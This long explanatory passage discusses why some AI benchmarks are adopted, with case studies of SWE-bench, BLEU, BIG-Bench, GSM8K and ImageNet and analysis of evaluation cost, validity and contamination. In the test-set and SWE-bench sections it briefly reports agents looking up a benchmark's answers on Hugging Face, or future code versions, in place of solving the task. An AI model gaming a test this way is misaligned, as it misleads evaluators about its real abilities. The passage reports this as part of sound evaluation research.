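Bean and colleagues examined whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, which psychologists call construct validity. Their 29 reviewers read papers from six leading conferences and found that only 53.4% gave evidence of it. Although 78.2% defined the ability being tested, nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately well.

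The review's eight recommendations include defining the ability being tested precisely, keeping unrelated difficulties such as strict answer formats from affecting the score, choosing questions that represent the whole task, and analysing models' errors. Bean and colleagues did not measure how widely benchmarks are used, so their results cannot show whether neglecting these steps makes researchers less likely to use a benchmark. Their results do show that a benchmark can be both popular and valid. They judged GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, although they would have liked an error analysis and a set of unpublished questions.

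In 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, directly measured the gap between SWE-bench Verified scores and real usefulness. It asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 open-source projects to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by AI models and decide whether they would merge each one into the project. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

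Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than automated test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, while others broke other parts of the software or failed to fix the problem.

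METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. METR also found some evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the 95% level and shrank when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

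METR's and OpenAI's findings about the tests can both be right because they checked different things. OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, and found faults in more than half of its 138 problems. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches that models had written for 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The two rates can differ because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong. METR's sample is also too small to rule out a considerably higher rate.

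SWE-bench Verified became a standard benchmark despite this gap, so its users evidently accepted an imperfect measure that a computer could score. Maintainers' decisions are closer to what software companies need, but they take expert time and vary from person to person. A builder can use both measures by having experts judge a sample of the answers that pass the automatic metric and publishing the share they accept beside the main score. METR needed only four maintainers to judge such a sample for five models.

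## Making the benchmark cheap to run and easy to start

Expert review like METR's works as an occasional check, but a team that changes its system every day can't wait for a panel each time. Machine translation researchers had this problem until 2002. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) pointed out that human evaluations of translations could take months and required labour that couldn't be reused. It proposed a program that compares a system's output with professional translations.

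A benchmark takes work to set up, and each run takes money and time. BLEU reduced all three, since scoring needed no paid judges, took little time and required only a short program and a set of reference translations.

### How BLEU replaced human judges

BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, typically up to a length of four. For each length, the precision pₙ is the share of the system's n-grams that also appear in the reference. Papineni (2002) explains that matches of single words reflect whether a translation has the right content, while longer matches reflect fluency. A system could get high precision by producing only a few safe words, so BLEU also penalises translations that are too short:

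BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − reference length / translation length).

Suppose the reference is "the train to Leeds leaves at nine", and a system writes "the train to Leeds leaves nine". BLEU's four n-gram precisions are 6/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, the brevity penalty is 0.85, and the score is 0.67. A second system writes "the train to Leeds leaves at ten" and scores 0.81, although it gives the wrong time. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out some of these misjudgments, but BLEU still measures overlap in wording rather than meaning.

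The field accepted this trade. Papineni and colleagues received a Test-of-Time award for the paper in 2018. Ruder cites a review that found 82% of machine translation papers from 2019 and 2020 used BLEU as their only metric, although researchers had proposed 108 alternatives in the previous decade and many of them agreed better with human judges. Low cost probably explains why researchers adopted BLEU, but it explains less well why they kept it, because many of the alternatives were automatic too. By then, researchers could also compare their BLEU results with nearly two decades of published scores.

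Ruder also cites the linguist Mark Liberman's view that decades-long research needs an efficient metric, which can be crude as long as it points in the right general direction. Once a technology is close to practical use, it needs a metric that fits the application. BLEU worked well for long-term research, but Ruder thinks it can no longer identify the best systems accurately.

### BIG-Bench and its smaller versions

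BIG-Bench's 204 tasks came from 450 authors at 132 institutions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) instead lists 212 tasks, but 170 of these are JSON tasks, which are files of fixed inputs and expected outputs. The other kind, which *LLMs4All* (2025) calls programmatic, includes games such as twenty questions, in which a program has to respond to the model's moves.

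Wei also complains that BIG-Bench scored models in two ways, so a team needed two sets of infrastructure. If a timetable question offers four departure times, in one method the harness picks the time to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the other method, the model writes a reply and the harness has to find the departure time in it. Wei adds that BIG-Bench had far too many subsets, and that some had so many examples that a run took a long time. He attributes the benchmark's limited use to these obstacles rather than to a lack of useful information.

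One of the two subsets that did better is BIG-Bench Lite, an official selection of 24 tasks. *GLM-130B* (2022) ran Lite "for economical consideration", even though it had just trained a 130-billion-parameter model. Lite takes less time to run but keeps the two scoring methods. *GLM-130B* compared the probabilities of the options on some tasks and had the model generate text on the rest.

BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks and 6,511 questions. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules used to choose the tasks. These rules excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human scores. They also excluded tasks whose metric was neither multiple choice nor exact match, and tasks on which the best model already beat the average human rater.

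No source here counts the use of all three versions, but their order of popularity is fairly clear. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) described both Lite and Hard as commonly used to evaluate new models. By 2025, Hard was the favoured version, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), and Wei names Claude, Gemini and Llama among the models whose developers used it. Kazemi and colleagues also call the full BIG-Bench a de facto standard, which is hard to reconcile with Wei's account unless people mostly used the subsets.

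The comparison supports Wei's diagnosis, but Hard differed from the full benchmark in more than the effort it required. Kazemi and colleagues think Hard succeeded because it was difficult for the best models of the time, a few simple rules could check every answer, and it covered a wide range of reasoning skills. They consider the range perhaps the most important reason. But the full benchmark had an even wider range, so range cannot explain why researchers preferred Hard. Lite and Hard are almost the same size, which suggests that once a benchmark is short enough, people choose a version for its difficulty and simple scoring.

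Simple scoring had a drawback here too. Eight of Hard's 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and another five have at most five options, so random guessing scores well. In one task about geometric shapes, the answer is "triangle" whenever the drawing instructions contain three line commands. The latest models scored above 90%, and their developers stopped reporting results on Hard.

### Shorter test sets

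A benchmark's builder can often remove most of the questions without changing the ranking. Suppose that all current models answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and all fail another 200. Only the remaining 200 affect the ranking. If one model gets 100 of these right and another gets 120, their full scores are 70% and 72%, while their scores on the 200 are 50% and 60%. The shorter benchmark gives the same ranking at a fifth of the cost, but the scores are different. It also won't measure progress if a later model solves questions that every earlier model failed.

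In *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, Perlitz and colleagues found that HELM's ranking stayed nearly the same with 100 to 200 times less computing, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Their procedure, Flash-HELM, first runs every model on a small sample and then uses more computing only on the models near the top. This suits a leaderboard because few readers care whether a model is 24th or 25th.

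Later methods choose the questions more carefully. Many use item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form, the theory gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

The information that a question provides about a model's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so the easier question provides about a fifth as much information. The tinyBenchmarks method used item response theory to cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about two percentage points. A random sample of 100 questions would have a standard error of up to five points.

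Such cuts usually change models' scores more than their rankings. *BenTo* (2024) compares results on the whole of MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard with results on about 5% of each. For both benchmarks, the subset put the models in the same order as the full version, with nine models on MMLU and eight on BIG-Bench Hard. On BIG-Bench Hard, however, one model's score fell from 70.2% to 64.2%, and another's rose from 45.3% to 49.6%. Preserving the order was also fairly easy, because the models' full scores ranged from about 25% to 70%. An error of two points matters little when scores are that spread out, but it could easily reverse the order of two leading models with close scores.

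Ye and colleagues searched for the tasks that best predict scores on the rest of BIG-Bench, and found a set as informative as BIG-Bench Hard but a third of its size. A benchmark builder can run this kind of search before release, using answers from models the team has already tested, and publish one official short version. If users choose their own short versions, they may pick different questions, and their scores will not be comparable.

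### What agent benchmarks cost

Benchmarks cost far more per task when they test agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per attempt.

The table gives the price of running one model through each benchmark once. The first three rows cover three leading models and come from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which took the prices from a public leaderboard in June 2026. The last two rows are for an older model from OpenAI's o1 series and come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

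| Benchmark | Task | Number of tasks | Cost of one pass | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 500 | $715–$935 | $1.43–$1.87 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Repairing software, with images | 517 | $641–$2,270 | $1.24–$4.39 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search | 165 | $122–$1,305 | $0.74–$7.91 |
| MLE-Bench | Machine-learning competitions | 75 | about $5,500 | about $73 |
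| PaperBench | Replicating research papers | 20 | about $9,500 | about $475 |

The cost of running an agent varies enormously even within one benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found costs from $0.08 to $32 per task on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, depending on the model and its scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and memory and controls when it retries). Spending more does not reliably improve the score. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

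An illustrative budget shows how the costs add up during development. Suppose an agent benchmark has 500 tasks at $1 each, and a team runs each of 20 model versions three times to average out random variation:

500 tasks × $1 × 3 runs × 20 versions = $30,000.

A benchmark of 1,000 short questions at $0.002 each, run once per version, costs

1,000 questions × $0.002 × 20 versions = $40.

The agent benchmark costs 750 times as much, and the assumed $1 is rather low for a leading model. At June 2026 prices for SWE-bench Verified, the same 60 passes would cost between $42,900 and $56,100.

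An agent run has no fixed price, because agents can solve more tasks if they are allowed to run longer. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests with different limits on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. But on a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

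The builder has to write a spending limit into the rules. A low limit keeps the benchmark affordable but cuts off the longest tasks first, which makes strong models look weaker than they are. AISI recommends reporting scores at several limits. A builder could make a modest limit standard, so that most groups can take part, and list scores from larger budgets separately. The leaderboard software in *AstaBench* (2025) calculates every run's cost from one frozen price list, which keeps old and new runs comparable when companies change their prices.

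Running tasks in parallel reduces delay without changing the model fees. If each of the 500 tasks takes 20 minutes, running them one after another takes almost seven days, while running 50 at a time takes a little over three hours. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines, and they say many leaderboards lack the latest models because serial runs are slow. Parallel runs cannot shorten a single task, however. MLE-Bench allows 24 hours for each competition, so a full result can take a day no matter how many machines a team has.

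### Reducing the cost of agent runs

The methods that shorten question sets work less well for agent benchmarks, because these start with fewer tasks and their results depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Across the agent benchmarks he studied, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The $30,000 in the illustrative budget would fall to between $9,000 and $16,800 if the remaining tasks cost the same on average.

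Ndzomga tested several ways of choosing tasks. In the hardest test, on agents whose scaffolds had played no part in the selection, the best method still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. Many of those pairs were far apart in score, so the error rate among close rivals is probably higher. Predictions of the full score worsened much more, explaining 90% of the variation in the easiest comparison but 65% with new scaffolds.

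This filter is of little use for a benchmark that is very hard at launch. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four tasks in the required range, and Ndzomga left it out of his main results. ProgramBench would have had no tasks in that range, because no model solved any of them at launch.

Shi and colleagues save money on individual tasks by stopping the agent once the outcome is predictable. In one example, an agent made the correct repair at step 23 but kept testing until step 45. They trained two small classifiers on earlier agents' runs, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the run stops and the prediction becomes the score. On SWE-bench Verified, this method stopped about 35% of runs early and saved 26% of the steps. Its predictions were correct 95% of the time.

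The agents' scores moved by 1.1 percentage points on average, and the ranking of 16 agents hardly changed. That accuracy is good enough for a team comparing its own drafts, but not for announcing a record on SWE-bench Verified, where the top scores are close together. The classifiers also need data from earlier runs, which a new benchmark does not have.

### Whom the cost excludes

High prices do not seem to put off the largest developers. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reports usage counts for two expensive agent benchmarks, with 57 for SWE-bench and 27 for the second version of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Training a leading model costs $50 million to $100 million, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, so even the $56,100 for 60 passes is about 0.1% of the lower figure.

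Effort and delay may matter more to these companies than money. Wei objected to BIG-Bench's infrastructure and the wait for results, and did not mention fees. A benchmark that a company can afford to run for a release may still be too slow or expensive to run daily during training. Perlitz and colleagues noted that evaluating every checkpoint of a model can cost more than training the model. A developer can run a cheap benchmark every day and an expensive one only before a release, so the two do not necessarily compete.

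High prices exclude universities, safety institutes and journalists. One run of GAIA can cost more than a graduate student's travel budget for a year. Running each of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's evaluations eight times would raise the bill from about $40,000 to $320,000. OpenAI released a cheaper version of PaperBench because many groups could not afford the full one. The cheaper version checks the code without executing it, which cuts the cost from about $9,500 to $4,200 but means it no longer tests whether the code reproduces a paper's results.

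Whether these exclusions hurt a benchmark's uptake depends on which users its builder wants. A benchmark can appear in every major model announcement while few academics work on it. A builder who wants papers that introduce new methods needs a version that a small group can run repeatedly, because the group has to test its method, several baselines and usually a few variants.

### The release package

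Setting up a benchmark can cost more than running it. Kapoor and colleagues report that, before they built their shared software, setting up one agent benchmark could take a person-week. If a researcher's week costs $2,000 (again an illustration), setup adds 7% to the $30,000 budget but costs fifty times as much as the $40 budget. When a benchmark is cheap to run, its builders help users far more by saving them an afternoon of debugging than by lowering the price of a run.

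A release should contain the data, the harness, and a list of the software the harness needs, with exact version numbers. Without these "pinned" versions, an update to one of those packages can break the benchmark or change its scores. But an agent may need different versions of the same packages, so Kapoor and colleagues run the agent and the benchmark in separate environments. Pinning also cannot control a model that runs on a company's servers. When OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for two models, several scaffolds stopped working. Some providers also replaced a model with another version under the same name without notice. The harness should therefore record the date and the exact model name with every score.

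In their guide for the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks and Woodside warn that some industry laboratories ban widely used packages for reasons such as security. A builder can avoid this problem by using few packages and asking someone at a large company to try the installation before release. They also recommend clean code and good documentation, because researchers who cannot work out how to use a benchmark may give up. This fits the finding that safety benchmarks with working code attract more citations than those with no code.

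The harness should include the code that builds the prompts. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) warn in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that prompts printed in papers are often incorrect or have been tidied for readers. Small changes in formatting can shift scores considerably, so two groups that reconstruct a prompt from the paper may get different results for the same model.

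*BenchmarkCards* (2024) offers a documentation template that covers a benchmark's purpose, data, languages and limitations, along with similar benchmarks. It also has entries for the legal terms of use and redistribution, and for how the builders got permission to use the data. The licence is worth considering early, because if it forbids redistribution, nobody can copy the questions into a shared tool, and if it forbids commercial use, companies may not run the benchmark at all.

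Shared tools remove much of the remaining work. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, which the research group EleutherAI has used since 2021, runs many benchmarks from one installation. Before it existed, researchers who wanted to test a model thoroughly had to rewrite each benchmark or install and debug dozens of small libraries. To add a benchmark, its builder writes a configuration file, or a short program in unusual cases, that specifies the data source, prompt, type of model output, and rules for extracting and scoring answers. Anyone who installs the harness can then run the benchmark on any supported model.

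Builders should write this file themselves. Many older benchmarks predate current language models, so they have no official way to prompt a model with their questions, and different groups do it differently. Biderman and colleagues found that, in a selection of prominent benchmarks, common practice now differs from the original paper's method for all except MMLU and MATH. For agent benchmarks, the equivalent step is to support a shared format such as Inspect, which AstaBench uses, or the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's interface. None of these sources measured whether including a benchmark in a shared evaluation tool leads more researchers to use it. A study of this would have to account for volunteers' tendency to add benchmarks that are already popular.

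### Public, hidden and split test sets

A public test set is the easiest to use, but its questions soon spread. Wei notes that they end up in papers, online forums and published examples of chatbot conversations, and from there they can get into training data. Agents can also look up answers during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task.

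| Test set | Effort for users | Protection against contamination | Work for the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Download and run | Weak | Little after release |
| Hidden | Submit a system or its answers, then wait | Strong while the questions stay secret | Running or scoring every submission |
| Public and hidden parts | Download and run the public part | Can reveal contamination of the public part | Running the hidden part on selected models |

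Wei thinks hiding the whole test set makes a benchmark much harder to use. Users cannot examine their model's mistakes, and a company may be unwilling to hand over an unreleased model. The questions also don't stay fully secret, because when the benchmark's builder tests a commercial model over the internet, the questions go to the company that runs it.

Chris Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, suggests releasing a public test set, keeping a private one and watching for models whose scores on the two differ substantially. Researchers can start immediately, and the private set gives them a reason to trust the public scores. The builder should divide the questions at random, since otherwise one set may be harder. Comparing several models also helps. If every model scores three points lower on the private set, its questions are probably harder, but if one model drops by ten points and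 the others by three, contamination is a likely explanation.

The private set has to be fairly large for this to work. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70%, and the benchmark has 1,000 public and 250 private questions. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 250) = 3.2 percentage points,

so only a difference of more than about six points would be significant. With 1,000 private questions, the threshold falls to four points. A few hundred private questions can expose a model that has memorised much of the public set, but not one that gained two or three points from leaks.

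Hidden questions also have to differ from the public ones in the right way. An agent built for booking trains might do well on new bookings at the same website and fail on every other one. If the benchmark is meant to measure skill with websites in general, the hidden part needs different websites. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* summarises a review of 17 agent benchmarks, which found that seven had no hidden tasks and another five hid the wrong kind.

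### Running the benchmark for others

Wei usually offers to run a new benchmark on other people's models for them. This spares them the setup and the fees, and he has noticed that people whose models do well like the benchmark and promote it. He praises HELM's team for doing the same on a larger scale and publicising the results. The approach works well with a private test set, which the builder has to run anyway, and it ensures all the scores come from the same harness.

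Offering free runs is much easier with a cheap benchmark. In the illustrative budgets, testing one model costs the builder $2 with short questions and $1,500 with agent tasks. The builder of an expensive benchmark could offer free runs to the first few groups, when each new user matters most, and ask later groups to pay the model fees. As part of the offer, the builder should publish every result under the same rules. Otherwise, developers will publicise only their good scores, and the leaderboard will make current models look better than they are.

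## Showing that progress is possible

Working on a benchmark is risky even when it is cheap to run and scores have plenty of room to improve. A top score of 2% may mean that nobody has tried very hard, or that no current method can do the task. A research group that wrongly assumes the task is feasible loses months and has nothing to publish. If someone has already raised the score, the next group knows that progress is possible and has a method to modify.

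### A baseline and a better method

In their Center for AI Safety guide, Hendrycks and Woodside recommend that a benchmark's launch paper include a trivial baseline and a modified method that scores higher. Reporting both scores encourages other researchers to work on the benchmark. Trying to beat the baseline also helps the benchmark's builders, because they run into obstacles they would not have noticed while writing questions.

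In the timetable benchmark, the trivial method could be to ask a small language model each question and take its answer. The modified method could have the model copy out the relevant rows before it chooses an answer. If this raises the score from 34% to 47%, readers learn that the way a model reads the table affects its score, and they will probably think of other things to try. If the score stays at 34%, the builders need to find out why. The harness may be cutting off long replies before the final answer, or some timetables may lack the necessary row. If the score jumps to 96%, the benchmark will have little room for improvement left when it is released.

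Goel has had similar experiences with his own datasets. When he tuned harnesses or trained small models on the data, their outputs often revealed shortcuts he had not expected. Builders should do this tuning on separate questions, or the first published gain will be inflated. They should also use the baseline that a competent newcomer would try first, because a careless one is too easy to beat.

The 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, followed this pattern. The OpenAI team first trained GPT-3 on worked solutions. In their better method, one model wrote many solutions to each problem, and a second model, called a verifier, was trained to pick the best. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that didn't use one. This showed readers that a better method could improve results as much as making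 the model almost thirty times larger.

### SWE-bench before Devin

The results in the SWE-bench launch paper of October 2023 were less encouraging. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues gave each model a problem report and some files selected by a keyword search, and asked for a code change in a single reply. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks, or about 45.

The SWE-bench paper reports two attempts to raise scores on its benchmark. The first was SWE-Llama, a model trained on about 10,000 similar problems from other projects. It learned to write usable changes, whereas the original model had mostly produced placeholders or unrelated code. But the larger version solved only 0.70% of the tasks, well below Claude 2. The second attempt gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human programmer had edited, which raised its score to 4.8%. A reader could reasonably conclude that neither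 special training nor a perfect file search would improve scores very much.

Few people worked on SWE-bench at first. John Yang told Latent Space that people hardly touched it in the first months, and Ofir Press recalls in Forward Future's *Revolutionizing Programming with SWE-bench and SWE-agent* that people "were afraid to even attempt it". SWE-bench's *Press* page lists one item of coverage from 2023 and then none until April 2024, when four appeared within ten days. The page is only a rough record of attention, because SWE-bench's creators maintain it and two of the four April items are their own.

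SWE-bench was difficult, and its awkward installation probably also deterred some users. Yang told Snorkel AI that the original release's reliance on conda, a tool for installing Python packages, was a nightmare for reproducibility. He had rejected a co-author's suggestion to use Docker, which packages a whole software environment, because the downloads were so large. But the installation does not explain why interest rose when it did, because the first team to report a high score was still using conda.

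### Devin and SWE-agent

That team was Cognition, a start-up that announced a programming agent called Devin in March 2024. Yang had learned of the result about two weeks earlier, from an email saying the company had a good score on his benchmark. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), dated 15 March, gives Devin's score as 13.86%, seven times the best unassisted score in the launch paper.

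Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark to save time, and Devin solved 79 of those 570 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 17%, so sampling error cannot explain Devin's large lead over Claude 2. But Devin could look through all the project's files, run code and correct its mistakes for up to 45 minutes, while Claude 2 had one attempt with the files it was given. Cognition acknowledged that neither of the earlier scores, 1.96% or 4.80%, was strictly comparable with Devin's.

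These details did not weaken the response. Among the reactions collected in *On Devin*, one person called the score "actually incredible", and another was more impressed after reading the details, because the earlier models had received help and Devin had not. But outsiders could not build on Devin, because Cognition published its test harness and Devin's code changes but not the agent itself.

In early April, the Princeton group behind SWE-bench released an open alternative, SWE-agent. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) reported that it solved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, or 12.47%, using GPT-4 Turbo. The difference from Devin's score is well within the margin of error.

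SWE-agent replaces the ordinary command line with a few commands designed for a language model. It shows 100 lines of a file at a time and does not list search results if there are more than 50. After each edit, it runs a linter (a program that checks code for obvious mistakes) and discards the edit if it is invalid. According to Forward Future, the team had struggled for weeks to get the agent to edit files correctly before Yang suggested the linter. Their initial goal was a score of 6%, which suggests that they set it before they knew of Devin's result. In effect, they supplied the better method that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend, about six months after the benchmark's launch.

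Accounts differ on which system made SWE-bench popular. Yang says Devin started the race, while Forward Future, which interviewed Press and two other members of the team, credits SWE-agent with the new interest. The two systems launched less than three weeks apart, so it would be hard to separate their effects using later usage figures.

### Better models or better agents

The published scores make it possible to compare the contributions of newer models and agents. The table combines results from Jimenez and colleagues, who later updated their paper with newer models, with those from Yang and colleagues. SWE-bench Lite is a 300-task subset of SWE-bench.

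| Model | Tasks | File search, one reply | Agent with ordinary command line | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | All 2,294 | 1.96% | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | All 2,294 | 3.79% | – | 10.46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | All 2,294 | 1.31% | – | 12.47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | 2.67% | 11.00% | 18.00% |

On SWE-bench, replacing Claude 2 with the newer Claude 3 Opus, without an agent, added less than two percentage points. Putting Claude 3 Opus into SWE-agent added almost seven more, and putting GPT-4 Turbo into it added eleven. On SWE-bench Lite, slightly over half of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement came from letting it run commands and see the results. The rest came from the design of SWE-agent's commands.

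Better models probably mattered too. Yang and colleagues also tried several other models, including Llama 3, which performed poorly as agents. An agent built on the models of October 2023 might have performed poorly as well. Most likely, models had recently become good enough to benefit from an agent, and the change barely showed up in tests that allowed only one reply.

The SWE-agent paper also gave other researchers plenty to work on. When the agent saw whole files instead of 100 lines, its score on Lite fell from 18.0% to 12.7%. A search tool that showed one match at a time lowered the score to 12.0%, worse than the 15.7% with no special search tool, because the agent tended to page through every match. Each of these scores has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller differences could be chance. Still, a student with no access to a model's internals could see that a week's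 work on the tools might gain several points.

Testing an agent in the SWE-bench launch paper would also have exposed a leak, because an agent could look up the solution in later versions of a project's code. Cognition had to delete all of those versions to test Devin. Yang says that researchers at Meta's FAIR laboratory later discovered models looking up solutions this way on SWE-bench. The one-reply baselines could not have revealed the problem, because those models had no access to the project's history.

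### Easier subsets and commercial interest

Jimenez and colleagues created Lite explicitly to encourage adoption. They thought the full benchmark was useful for measuring long-term progress but "potentially intimidating" for people building their first systems. Lite favours self-contained bug fixes, and SWE-agent scores about 1.5 times as high on it as on the full benchmark. Lite is also cheaper to run, costing up to $1,200 at SWE-agent's limit of $4 per task, compared with $9,200 for the full benchmark.

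By May 2024, academic groups were trying other approaches. *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) used SWE-bench to test a method in which a model explores several lines of reasoning. It also described MAGIS, a system that divides the work among agents with different roles.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) followed on 13 August. OpenAI had its own reason to want a reliable version, since autonomous software engineering was a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework for tracking dangerous capabilities. The 500 tasks in Verified were mostly small. Epoch AI reports that the annotators expected an experienced engineer to need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. By January 2025 Anthropic was publicising its Claude 3.5 Sonnet results on Verified, and the SWE-bench leaderboard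 eventually accepted over 300 entries, although many of the tasks later proved faulty.

Commercial interest probably contributed a lot to this growth. Companies were starting to sell programming agents, and SWE-bench measured something close to what their customers would pay for. The older standard, HumanEval, was also becoming less useful. Communications of the ACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* describes it as saturated and made up mostly of puzzles unlike an engineer's daily work. Yang told Snorkel AI that SWE-bench was adopted partly because its format, in which unit tests check the code, was familiar.

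Devin's launch showed a large audience that SWE-bench scores could improve. SWE-agent was close to release and would have shown researchers the same thing within weeks. Without Devin, academics would probably still have started using the benchmark that spring, but companies might have taken longer to notice it.

Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, argues that the best benchmarks are ones that current systems fail miserably, because the failures direct effort to where it is most valuable. His main example is SWE-bench, but he was writing on 8 May 2024, when the top score on its leaderboard was already 12.5%. SWE-bench had attracted very little effort during the months when the top score was about 2%.

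### Prominent results on GSM8K and MATH

Wei noticed that each successful benchmark has a big paper claiming some victory on it, and SWE-bench fits this pattern. The observation is partly circular, because his definition of success already includes use in breakthrough papers. The individual cases are more informative because they show what kind of victory attracts other researchers.

Chain-of-thought prompting showed that progress was possible on GSM8K. Wei and his colleagues at Google introduced the method in January 2022, about three months after the benchmark's release. They put eight worked examples in the prompt so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering. Google's PaLM model solved 17.9% of the problems with ordinary prompting and 56.9% with the worked examples.

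The new score was an unremarkable record, since GPT-3 with a verifier had already reached 55%. The result attracted researchers because a change that took an afternoon to copy and required no training had raised the score by 39 points. Many of them went on to vary the examples, sample several chains of reasoning or try different models.

The same paper tested the method on four other sets of arithmetic problems, and PaLM gained about 2 to 14 points on them. PaLM had already scored around 70% or more on three of those sets with ordinary prompting. It had more room to improve on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps, and writing out the reasoning helps most on such problems. A prominent paper can therefore encourage work on one benchmark much more than on another in the same results table.

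Progress on MATH took longer. In the launch paper of March 2021, making GPT-2 fifteen times larger raised the score only from 5.4% to 6.9%, so scaling alone looked hopeless. In June 2022, Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical and scientific text, reached 33.6%, while PaLM itself scored 8.8%. When Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer, it scored 50.3%. These gains were startling at the time, though models have since saturated both benchmarks.

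A model's success is not enough on its own to attract researchers to a benchmark. The paper that introduced PaLM in April 2022 reported in its abstract that the model had outperformed the average human on BIG-Bench. This claim was prominent and easy to understand, but according to Wei, it did not make up for the trouble of running BIG-Bench.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is the best-known case of a benchmark and a breakthrough making each other famous. Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published the dataset in 2009, with 3.2 million labelled photographs in 5,247 categories. An annual challenge began in 2010, using 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Its main metric was top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label was not among a system's five best guesses.

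The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. Their entry, later known as AlexNet, used deep convolutional neural networks, which learn visual features from images instead of relying on features researchers design by hand. Some of the networks had trained on additional ImageNet pictures, but without that extra data the error was still only 16.4%. The test set had 100,000 images, so chance could not explain a lead that large.

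AlexNet was also practical for other groups to reproduce. One network took less than a week to train on two consumer graphics cards, and Krizhevsky released his code. Convolutional networks dominated the challenge the next year, and by 2014 the winning error was 6.7%.

Before AlexNet appeared in 2012, teams had already entered two annual ImageNet challenges and made modest progress, so AlexNet cannot explain why they first took up the benchmark. It helps explain why ImageNet then became important to people outside the field, including researchers who had given up on neural networks.

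### Whether breakthroughs choose popular benchmarks

The order of events at ImageNet suggests that the prominent paper in Wei's pattern could be as much a result of the benchmark's popularity as a cause of it. Preferential attachment applies to breakthrough papers too, since a team with a strong new method has good reason to pick a benchmark that readers already know.

SWE-bench is the clearest exception, because it had hardly any users when Cognition chose it. Cognition said it chose the benchmark because unit tests give a clear pass or fail and the tasks come from real projects, whereas HumanEval tests only standalone functions. GSM8K was also too new in January 2022 to have many users. Hindsight weakens this second example, though, because Wei's team tried five arithmetic benchmarks and people remember GSM8K for how large its gain was.

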